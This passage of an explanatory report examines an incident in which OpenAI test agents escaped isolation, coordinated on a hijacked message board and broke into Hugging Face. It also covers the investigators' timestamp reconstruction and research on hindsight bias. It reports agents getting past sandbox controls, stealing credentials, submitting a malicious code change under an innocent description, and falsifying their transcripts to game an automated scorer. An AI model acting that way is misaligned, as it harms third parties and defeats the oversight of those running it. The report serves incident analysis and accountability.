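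The summary also quotes an agent's claim to have run a command on a Hugging Face server at 17:24:54 on 11 July. The technical report puts the first confirmed command at 16:07. A time zone difference alone wouldn't explain the gap of about 78 minutes, but the agent may have been describing a later success.

The number of agents became clear only with the August investigation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests, and Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 1,200 used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody could have worked out these figures from Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions, because one agent can take many actions and several agents can share the same tools.

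The revised account of the agents' motive depended on the transcripts. ExploitGym agents had to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks were apparently impossible. The 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, within hours of finding each other the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, so they searched Hugging Face mainly for information about the scoring.

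An agent looking for answers and an agent looking for scoring rules might search for the same files, so Hugging Face's logs alone could easily have supported the first theory. On 26 August, OpenAI's technical report still described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but its summary published the same day said that most agents already had the correct flag. The newer explanation fits the agents' written reasoning better, though some of the 700 may have had other aims.

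### Whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents

The irreversible step is harder to choose than in Tempe, because the harm grew over several days. A strict choice is 04:38 on 11 July, when a Hugging Face production server first disclosed internal secrets. Hugging Face could still replace the credentials and limit the damage after that, but stopping the tests would not have prevented the break-in.

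OpenAI's response on 19 July gives a rough measure of how long it takes to stop the tests. Staff began stopping them 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, but didn't fully block new ones until the next day. Even if we allow a full day, there was plenty of time to stop the tests after each of the earlier warnings.

| Date | What the records contain | What people knew then | What became clear later |
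|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call responders linked it to ExploitGym agents that were exchanging messages through the package server | Agents had gained administrator access to the server the evening before |
| 5 July | An unauthorised administrator account and other changes to the server | Responders knew that someone or something had taken control of it; the leaders of the response did not grasp the importance of the message board | Agents were still finding new ways to cooperate and get out |
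| 7 July | OpenAI restarted the cyber tests | Staff knew they had fixed the flaw they had identified | The server had other flaws, and agents reached the internet by 00:06 on 8 July |
| 11 July | Secrets disclosed at 04:38 and commands run from 16:07 | Nobody at OpenAI is known to have noticed | Agents were posting Hugging Face's credentials on their message board by 05:04 |

#### The alert on 27 June

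The alert came about two weeks before the break-in. On-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. An alert about hacking during a test of hacking skills may have looked routine. But OpenAI says the responders had also linked the activity to agents that were using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. If the responders understood this that day, they knew that the agents' isolation had failed, which was a good reason to stop the test.

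OpenAI wrote that description two months later, so the phrase "message board" may reflect what it had learned since. The original alert and notes from the time would show how much the responders understood then. The same problem arose with the handwritten note about alarms in FirstEnergy's control room.

Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from tests launched on or after 7 July. The alert would have changed what happened in July only if it had also led someone to the administrator accounts or led managers to keep later tests from starting. The records of those accounts already existed, but responders identified the takeover only after the outage eight days later.

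#### The compromised server on 5 July

OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, nearly five and a half days before the break-in. Its staff responded quickly to the technical problem they had found. They took the server offline that day, preserved its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the server's developer.

They paid much less attention to why the agents had done it. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent using the message board and getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, the on-call responders had apparently connected another run with the board. Yet OpenAI says the leaders of the July response were unaware of the board or its importance. FirstEnergy's computer staff had likewise received warnings that never reached the operators who needed them.

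It would be wrong to blame OpenAI's July responders for ignoring information they didn't have, but the company had that information and more than a month to pass it on.

#### The restart on 7 July

The restart was probably the clearest chance to intervene. OpenAI could have kept the tests off while its staff examined the server's preserved data, so nobody had to react within seconds or even hours. The Post Office had the same advantage, because it could delay a prosecution until someone had checked the logs.

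OpenAI had a reasonable case for restarting. Its staff had rebuilt the server, fixed the known flaw and restricted what agents could request from it. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed. But agents had got onto the internet in May and taken over the server in June by a different route, which was a strong reason to expect them to keep looking for weaknesses after staff had fixed one. At 00:06 on 8 July, at most a little more than a day after the restart, an agent reached an outside website.

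The break-in came 3 days and 4½ hours after that moment. OpenAI had the agents' activity in its records, but it does not report any alert about it during those days. It says its current monitoring, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have warned the security team more than a day before the break-in. Under its new procedure, the system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

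That would have left enough time. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning how these agents had behaved, so the claim needs the same caution as Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash.

#### The break-in on 11 July

Once agents had obtained Hugging Face's secrets, it was too late to prevent the break-in, but people could still have prevented much of the later harm. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers about eleven and a half hours after obtaining the secrets, and they downloaded its source code about 44 hours after the first disclosure.

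OpenAI had no known cue at this stage because nobody there had connected the agents' activity with an outside company. Hugging Face was better placed to notice the attack, which was on its own systems. It said in its notice of Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July, when the recovered actions end, or later. It has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". This suggests the weekend slowed its response, although Hugging Face does not say when the first useful alert appeared.

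### OpenAI's admission and the remaining criticism

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with "the benefit of hindsight", "some early signals identified in this report could have ...". It did not name the signals. The hindsight qualification is fair for activity that nobody had noticed, since people tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it. It is a weaker defence of the decisions made on 27 June and 7 July, because staff had already found evidence of misbehaving agents by then.

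Forlini concluded from the report that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate. She also noted that OpenAI had still not published the instructions it gave the agents, and that its report contained much less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. Without the instructions, outsiders can't check how clearly OpenAI told the agents to stay within the test.

Criticism had begun before the August reports. At a press event on 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident because the company was still investigating (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and to release details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the first disclosure "a PR announcement first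 and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

Dubach is more sympathetic. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, he argues that the public account changed because the evidence changed, and he considers the limited claims in the first notice appropriate for what Hugging Face knew at the time. New evidence also explains the revised motive well, since investigators had to read far more of the agents' reasoning to reach it. It does less to explain why the July disclosure omitted the 27 June warning. OpenAI had that alert before the attack, so it must either have not yet connected the alert with the incident or have chosen not to publish it.

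Outsiders still rely heavily on OpenAI's account of these decisions. The company says advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but it does not say whether those findings included the advice of 27 June or the decision to restart. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's report, and how OpenAI conducted its investigation was outside the scope of their work.

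## How outside investigators rebuilt the times of the agents' actions

The transcripts that OpenAI gave its outside investigators had no timestamps for the agents' individual actions. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available.

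Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when each agent acted. Without times, they could follow one agent from step to step but couldn't easily line up its actions with those of hundreds of others. They built a first version of their method during two days at OpenAI's offices in early August and revised it substantially on their next visit.

### Estimating a time for every action

The method worked as follows:

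1. The investigators looked for moments when an agent saw the real time. For example, it might have run a command that displays the date, or received a reply from a web server with the current time attached.
2. Between two such moments, they assumed that every message in the transcript took equally long. A message here is one action or one stretch of reasoning.
3. Before the first known time and after the last, they extended the trend if at least four known times nearby fitted a straight line. Otherwise, they relied on the transcript's approximate start or end time.

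An AI system wrote the program that collected the known times. The program accepted a time only if it came from the right kind of command and its result, because a transcript can contain many dates unrelated to the present. It also rejected times that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end. For the early part of a transcript, the investigators sometimes added the time of the agent's first post on the message board.

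If an agent saw the time *t*₁ at message *n*₁ and *t*₂ at message *n*₂, the estimated time of a message *n* between them is:

*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*n* − *n*₁) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁)

Suppose an agent saw the time 14:00 at message 200 and 14:10 at message 240. Message 210 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. But if one command between messages 200 and 210 ran for six minutes, and the other steps shared the remaining four minutes equally, the agent reached message 210 at about 14:06:55, almost four and a half minutes later than estimated. The estimates still keep the transcript's messages in the right order, but may put them in the wrong order relative to another agent's actions.

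Agents often saw the real time only because they had accessed the internet without permission. That access made their actions easier to date, so investigators may have fewer known times for agents that stayed isolated.

The investigators also adjusted the estimates for resets, in which an agent's working environment crashed and returned to an earlier state. OpenAI removed the details of that adjustment from the published report, so outsiders can't check it.

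### How far off the estimates were

To test the method, the investigators hid one known time, estimated it from the known times around it, and compared the two. They did this for about 139,000 known times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 90% of the estimates were within about a minute. About 280 estimates (0.2%) were off by more than five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours, but the fifth worst was off by about 20 minutes.

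These results probably make the method look more accurate than it was for a typical action, because the known times tended to cluster. If an agent checked the time at 10:00, 10:01 and 10:02, and then not again until 13:00, the test could hide 10:01 and easily estimate it from the known times a minute either side. It couldn't check the estimate for an action at 11:30, because nobody knows when that action really happened. The 139,000 cases average more than 100 per transcript, but a transcript could still have long stretches with none.

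The test also required a known time on each side, so it didn't measure errors near the start or end of a transcript. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge both limits and write that some estimates there, or where known times were sparse, may be off by hours.

The investigators had one check on their estimates for actions without a known time. They sent OpenAI a list of 20 actions, and OpenAI retrieved the exact times. Ten were actions at which an agent had seen the time, and the investigators' times for these were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such actions, and the estimates for those were right to within a few minutes.

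That is reassuring, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all in-between estimates were badly wrong, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The check also shows that OpenAI could retrieve exact times for individual actions, though it said it lacked the time and computing power to do so for all of them.

### An event that seemed to come too early

Some agents learned to falsify entries in their own transcripts and shared their techniques on the message board. The investigators used an AI system to search for such tampering, and it flagged one case that appeared to have happened well before the board existed.

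The investigators think that time is wrong. If it were right, an agent would have worked out on its own how to falsify its record, before it could have learned anything from the board. They suggest that the transcript was out of order, the estimated time was far off, or the event wasn't tampering at all.

They are probably right, given how large the errors could be in places. But they rejected the result partly because it didn't fit the rest of their account, much as the Task Force in Ohio reconsidered recorded times that didn't fit its simulation. An investigator who always does this will never discover that the account is wrong. They did at least report the odd result in a footnote, so others can re-examine it.

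It is also uncertain which agent tampered first on 9 July. At least three agents appear to have falsified an entry shortly before the agent whose technique spread to the others, but the investigators say inaccurate times are one possible explanation for this order. It is clear whose technique spread, because other agents read that agent's post, tried the technique and wrote about the result.

The investigators relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. This tracing establishes a causal order, so much of their account doesn't depend on the estimated times.

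The agents' "mailboxes" show why a causal link is more useful than a sequence of times. One agent created a personal folder for replies on 9 July, and another did the same about five hours later. The second agent's written reasoning suggests that it had the idea independently after struggling with the crowded main page, although from the times alone it could have copied the first. The next day, a third agent inspected somebody else's folder and wrote that it would adopt the new convention, which is good evidence of copying.

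### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The estimated times can only be useful if the transcripts include the right agents, and at first most of them were missing.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board data | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000 reconstructed entries, then all 1.2 million | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | All 1.2 million | First estimated times; the investigators still couldn't tell how sophisticated the coordination was |
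| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | All 1.2 million | History of the agents' joint projects; falsified entries discovered |

OpenAI had collected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. That is a sensible way to find the attackers quickly, but it can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways.

To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board, leaving out pieces of files. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote those fifteen and could trace only three messages. OpenAI traced six in a more detailed search. It repeated the analysis with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of those. Because the search missed some matches, the investigators estimate the true share at roughly 30%.

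In a sample of 15 messages, the difference between three and six could be little more than chance, but in a sample of 300, the sampling error on a result of 25% is only about five percentage points either way. The transcripts behind the first two drafts were almost certainly missing more than two-thirds of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time it selected every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. The investigators repeated their check with 100 new messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more. (The detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so they may have counted one message twice.)

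From this, the investigators conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Both are reasonable best estimates, but with a sample of 100, the true share of activity could plausibly be anywhere between about 86% and 97%.

The check also can't detect an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main message board, because the investigators drew their sample from that board and OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for it. A larger sample from the board wouldn't reveal such an agent. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package server. The investigators found this plausible but didn't check it carefully. They also saw agents exchanging files elsewhere, including through Hugging Face.

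Tracing the messages also showed that a run didn't always end when its transcript did. Three of the sampled messages appeared on the board between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after the author's transcript stopped. A background program had sent one of them, so that agent may already have finished. In the other two cases, the transcript was probably cut short while the agent kept running.

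The fuller data also changed how the investigators read some entries. They had taken "PHASEONE" on the message board for a stage of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually that of an important coordinator. Every message containing the word had been available to them since the first visit, but they needed the coordinator's transcript to interpret it correctly.

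### Falsified entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that an agent had falsified. Those entries don't accurately show which command ran or what it returned.

The agents did this because they thought a scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering; under a looser definition, about half did. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

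All the successful falsifications that the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents generally did not alter their written reasoning, which often described exactly what they had done. This was lucky, because a log of actions alone would have been much harder to interpret. If an agent writes that it is about to fake a result and the next result is odd, a reader can work out what happened.

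An earlier search for deceptive behaviour had missed the falsified entries. The investigators found some while following up on that search, then ran a new search for tampering. The new search also missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the real share is probably somewhat higher than 7%.

More sophisticated tampering might leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues argue that a falsification that erases its own evidence would take much more skill than the crude tests they found, so if agents had learned to do it, some attempts of middling quality should have turned up. This argument is good for agents that learned from each other in public but weaker for an agent that worked alone. The investigators found no agent that had managed to change earlier entries in the real transcripts by 13 July, but they can't rule it out. OpenAI has since said that agents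 got further into its systems between 13 and 19 July, and it copied the message board only on 20 July.

The falsified entries could in theory have affected the estimated times too, because the method relies on the times shown in command results. Nothing in the report suggests that an agent faked any of those times. A single false time would probably have stood out from the times around it, but a consistent set of false times could have passed the checks.

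### Relying on AI to read the transcripts

People couldn't have read all this material in the time available. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens of ordinary English. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 working years, and many of the transcripts were several times longer.

The investigators used AI agents, mainly running GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of the reading and checked selected passages themselves. In *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (2026), Perrigo reports that this used an estimated $400,000 in OpenAI model credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

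The AI agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. Together, the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings.

The AI agents that investigators used for analysis also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The AI agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk called the AI analysis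 "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had deliberately misled them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Using a different company's model for part of the work might have reduced this risk, though that model could have been just as likely to accept false claims.

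These problems affect the findings about the agents' motives much more than the estimated times. The investigators could check the times against known values, so a serious programming mistake would probably have appeared as a large error. They had no similar check for motives, which they studied by having an AI agent classify 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in how the test was scored and 89 in finding solutions. It judged scoring to be the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts to be the main motive for about 30%.

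The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The change of motive in the August reports is therefore plausible but less certain than the timing. It helps that the investigators also read many passages of the agents' reasoning themselves, although AI agents had usually selected those passages.

### The dispute over independence

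OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, on matters such as the order of events, the agents' reasoning and any attempts to hide their actions. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

METR had published a proposal for such investigations just before the work began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR considered necessary, which was much more than it received.

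| METR's proposal | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | No access to the research prototype behind about 95% of the attackers, which OpenAI said it had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, after two requests for broader data |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; how training had led to the behaviour was out of scope |
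| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI's offices |

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. They state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

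Critics argue that these terms gave OpenAI too much control. The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and limited the work to the week of the attack. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published in Mother Jones, pointed to the short visits and the reliance on AI agents. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI. The article is mainly about a later programme, in which OpenAI invited four organisations, including METR, to assess its models. OpenAI can choose which staff some of the assessors speak to, and it described METR's part as narrower than METR had proposed.

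Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their findings. They took no payment beyond the free credits, and they praise OpenAI for involving them early and answering their questions.

OpenAI didn't have to give outside investigators access, and Platformer noted that the company had no obligation to publish this level of detail. Investigators who depend on an invitation have a reason to keep the company satisfied, even if it never explicitly pressures them. The NTSB also relied on Uber's data when it investigated the Tempe crash, but it didn't need Uber's goodwill to investigate later crashes.

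OpenAI's handling of the missing transcripts counts partly in its favour. On 3 August, the investigators proposed using a broader set of data but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, which was faster. Nine days later, after its own analysis confirmed that most of the relevant activity was missing, it invited the investigators back to study a fuller set. It would have had little reason to do that if it were determined to hide its agents' behaviour.

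The estimated times are among the findings least exposed to OpenAI's influence. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and the 20 exact times, so the check wasn't fully independent. But the known times came from more than a hundred thousand separate moments, some of them in replies from outside web servers, and would have been hard to alter consistently. OpenAI's control over the scope is a bigger problem, because it kept the investigators from some of the most important questions about what OpenAI's staff knew and did.

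### Where an error of minutes matters

The errors of two estimated times add up. If each estimate is right to within five minutes, the order is certain only when the estimates are more than ten minutes apart. The following examples range from days to seconds.

| Question | Time involved | Would an error of minutes matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Could OpenAI have prevented the break-in by stopping the tests once an agent reached the internet? | About 3 days and 4½ hours | No |
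| Could anyone have acted between the first disclosure of secrets and the first command on a Hugging Face server? | About 11½ hours | No |
| Did a dangerous experiment stop several agents at once? | 5 minutes | Yes |
| Could another agent have objected to a risky proposal? | About 40 seconds | Yes |

The third question concerns a group of agents testing a way to tamper with their own transcripts. After the volunteers went silent, another agent warned the group to stop. The investigators found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. This is consistent with the experiment having disabled them. But if the times were off by two or three minutes, some of the seven could have stopped outside that period, and the investigators didn't confirm the cause.

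In the fourth case, an agent announced a risky action and said it would go ahead unless somebody objected. It waited about 40 seconds, and nobody objected. To find out whether another agent had time to object, an investigator would need to know when that agent read the message, probably to within a few seconds, and the estimated times aren't that precise.

Errors of hours are rarer but could affect larger conclusions. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped, including the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs, but they don't know what it was and didn't check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. If they are right, the attack lost most of its force without anyone intending to stop it, about a day and a half before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

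Estimated times are least reliable at the ends of transcripts, and the records sometimes break off early. In this case, however, activity also fell sharply on the message board, which was a separate record with its own timestamps, so incomplete transcripts alone are unlikely to explain the change.

More precise times for the agents' actions would do little to settle whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped the tests, because the agents' transcripts can't show what the staff understood at the time.

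## How people judge afterwards whether there was time to act

People who ask whether OpenAI's staff or FirstEnergy's operators should have acted sooner already know what happened next. Psychologists have found that this knowledge makes people judge more harshly, even when they otherwise have the same facts as the person they are judging. Slow-motion video can also make viewers feel that someone had longer to act. Even careful investigators can go wrong by comparing the time available with an average response time, since many people respond much faster or slower than average.

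### Judging what was foreseeable

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it has happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975, in experiments described by Baron and Hershey (1988) in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. Participants read about a situation and estimated the probability of several possible outcomes. Fischhoff told some of them which outcome had occurred, then asked what probabilities people who didn't know it would give. They overestimated the probability those people gave to that outcome.

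The participants also rated how relevant each fact in the description was, and their ratings depended on the outcome Fischhoff had given them. This could easily affect which cue an investigator chooses. A warning that looked like one of many at the time may stand out once the investigator knows what followed. If the investigator then starts the intervention window at that warning, the margin will look larger than it was.

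Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight also affects findings of fault. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates about half an hour of recorded testimony on a city's new drawbridge. In winter, ice or a loose boat could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage.

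The students had to apply a common American test of negligence. Under this test, a party should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. The city therefore needed an operator if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year. Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing before any flood, and the others at a trial after one.

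| Setting | Students who wanted an operator or held the city liable |
|---|---|
| Planning hearing, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial, after a flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial, with instructions to imagine other outcomes | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The sample was small, so the true gap between the hearing and the trials could plausibly be from about 11 to 54 percentage points. Kamin and Rachlinski also left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff must prove the case, which may have made the gap larger than it would be in court. The students also decided alone instead of deliberating as jurors do.

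The experiment doesn't show which group was right about the flood. One witness, a retired dock inspector, said boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years. Another had seen none in ten years, and a loose boat wouldn't always cause a flood. The students at the hearing may have underestimated the danger, and Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people might do this with events that haven't happened yet. Even if the students did, most people would afterwards have judged the city negligent for making the choice that most people would have made in advance.

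Researchers have since studied hindsight bias in many settings, including medicine and accident investigation. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that found more than 800 articles on it. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler found the bias both when comparing different people's judgments and when comparing the same people's judgments before and after they learned the outcome.

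Hindsight bias doesn't appear in every measure. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, but their memories of what they had expected still shifted towards what had happened. This is a good reason to prefer notes made at the time over a witness's later memory of how worrying a warning seemed.

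### Judging a decision by its result

People can also judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias. Unlike hindsight bias, it doesn't require anyone to misjudge how likely the outcome was.

In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On average, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

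Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should count. Seven said it shouldn't, but on average those seven had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with simple gambles, in which nobody could have extra information. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

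This last result matters for timelines because investigators often work out what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The Task Force's finding that cutting 1,500 megawatts could have averted the 2003 blackout is useful to engineers, but it may also make the operators' failure to cut power look less reasonable than it was given what they knew.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one outcome, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating. They rated decisions that led to success 1.78 on average, and those that led to failure 0.68. The difference was about 1.1 standard deviations when a physician made the decision and 0.8 when the patient did, both large effects.

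Unlike the students in 1988, most of these participants thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said that it definitely or probably shouldn't, and even they rated successful decisions higher than failed ones, at 1.71 against 0.96. No group rated the decision without learning the outcome, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from praise for success and how much from blame for failure. The amount of extra blame is what matters for accident investigations, since investigators rarely examine decisions that turned out well.

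### When a bad outcome is real evidence

The outcome of a decision is some evidence of whether the decision was good. Baron and Hershey point out that someone judging a decision often doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew, and the outcome can provide a clue about the missing information. If all we know about a decision is that it ended in disaster, we have some reason to suspect it was a bad one.

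An accident can be evidence that the operator is careless. Suppose that 10% of operators are careless, and that 4% of careless operators and 1% of careful ones have an accident in a given year. Out of 1,000 operators, 4 careless and 9 careful ones would have an accident, so learning of an accident raises the chance that the operator is careless from 10% to about 31%. That is a good reason to investigate the operator, but most operators who have accidents are careful.

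The outcome should count for less as investigators learn more about the decision itself. If they have a complete record of what an operator saw, knew and did, they learn nothing more from the accident about whether the operator was careful. Few investigators have such a record. For example, outsiders still don't know exactly what OpenAI's responders understood on 27 June, so they can reasonably treat the later break-in as weak evidence that the response was poor.

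Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a reason to deceive the people judging them. A company that controls the records of its own accident may have such a reason. If investigators ignored the outcome and relied only on what the company said it knew, the company could more easily avoid blame by withholding evidence.

But people give weight to outcomes even when those outcomes carry no information, as they did with the gambles. Some of Baron and Hershey's participants defended this by treating luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good result showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

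### Slow motion and the feeling of having time

A video can accurately show how long an event lasted and still mislead viewers about how much time someone had to act. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016) ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a real murder and replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion were more likely to think the act was intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act.

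According to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*, slow-motion viewers felt that the person had more time, even when they knew how much time had really passed. An on-screen clock can therefore correct a viewer's estimate in seconds but leave the impression that the person had time to think.

Showing the video at both speeds helped more. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, this reduced the bias but did not remove it, according to the abstract of *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016). Medical Xpress (2016) reports that viewers who saw both versions were still just under twice as likely to vote for a first-degree murder conviction as those who saw only the normal-speed version. These results cast doubt on the argument, made by prosecutors in one murder case, that jurors couldn't be biased because they had seen both versions (WTTW's *Actions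 Seen as More Intentional in Slow Motion, Study Finds*).

Studies of football referees have found mixed effects of slow motion. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, it led referees to choose more severe penalties. But *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* found no significant difference in elite officials' judgments of intent. Training may protect officials from the effect, or slow motion may affect the choice of penalty more than the judgment of intent. Either way, results from ordinary viewers may not apply to an experienced accident investigator.

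Nobody in these experiments judged whether a person had time to prevent an accident, but the findings are still fairly relevant to that question because the researchers traced part of the effect to viewers' sense of available time. Viewers can in principle recover the real duration by multiplying the clip's length by its speed. At a quarter of normal speed, for example, the two seconds in which Herzberg is visible in the Tempe video would last eight seconds. But *Time and video speed perception* describes earlier work in which people's estimates of a clip's length and its speed were unrelated, so it is unclear whether viewers do anything like this calculation.

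People also judge an officer's actions as less intentional in footage from the officer's own body camera than from a dashboard camera, according to *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*. In 393 police videos from the same paper, the officer wearing the camera was visible 37% of the time in body-camera footage and 54% in dashboard footage. An investigator with only one recording should therefore be cautious about inferring a person's intentions from it, even when it is played at normal speed.

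### How long drivers take to respond

The margin also depends on how much time a person needs to act, which researchers have studied closely in drivers who have to take over from an automated system. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies that had 4,556 participants in total. They measured the time from a warning or a critical event on the road until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

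The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers in the slowest condition had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry, and their times don't show how quickly they could have acted in an emergency.

The table shows how much the average changed when researchers compared two conditions within the same study.

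| Comparison | Change in average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| More time available, instead of less | +1.35 |
| Holding a device, instead of not holding one | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of staying alert* | +1.19 |
| Hands-free visual task, instead of no task | +0.29 |
| Request to take over, instead of no request | −0.58 |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 |
| Audible warning, instead of a visual one alone* | −1.41 |

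*Based on five or fewer studies.

An investigator has to decide which of these conditions to assume. Most people in a real accident are facing that emergency for the first time, so times from practised participants are probably too short. Whether to assume a distracted driver is harder to decide and, like the choice of cue in Tempe, depends on whether the investigator is judging the driver or the company. The slower times of drivers with phones shouldn't excuse a driver who broke the rules by holding one, but they are relevant to whether the manufacturer's warning came early enough.

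The time drivers appear to need also depends on when researchers stop counting. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk during Conditionally Automated Driving*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press a button, then another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control of the car. In one case, regaining control took 21.2 seconds. Counting only until the button press would miss more than half the average total time.

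#### Why an average misleads

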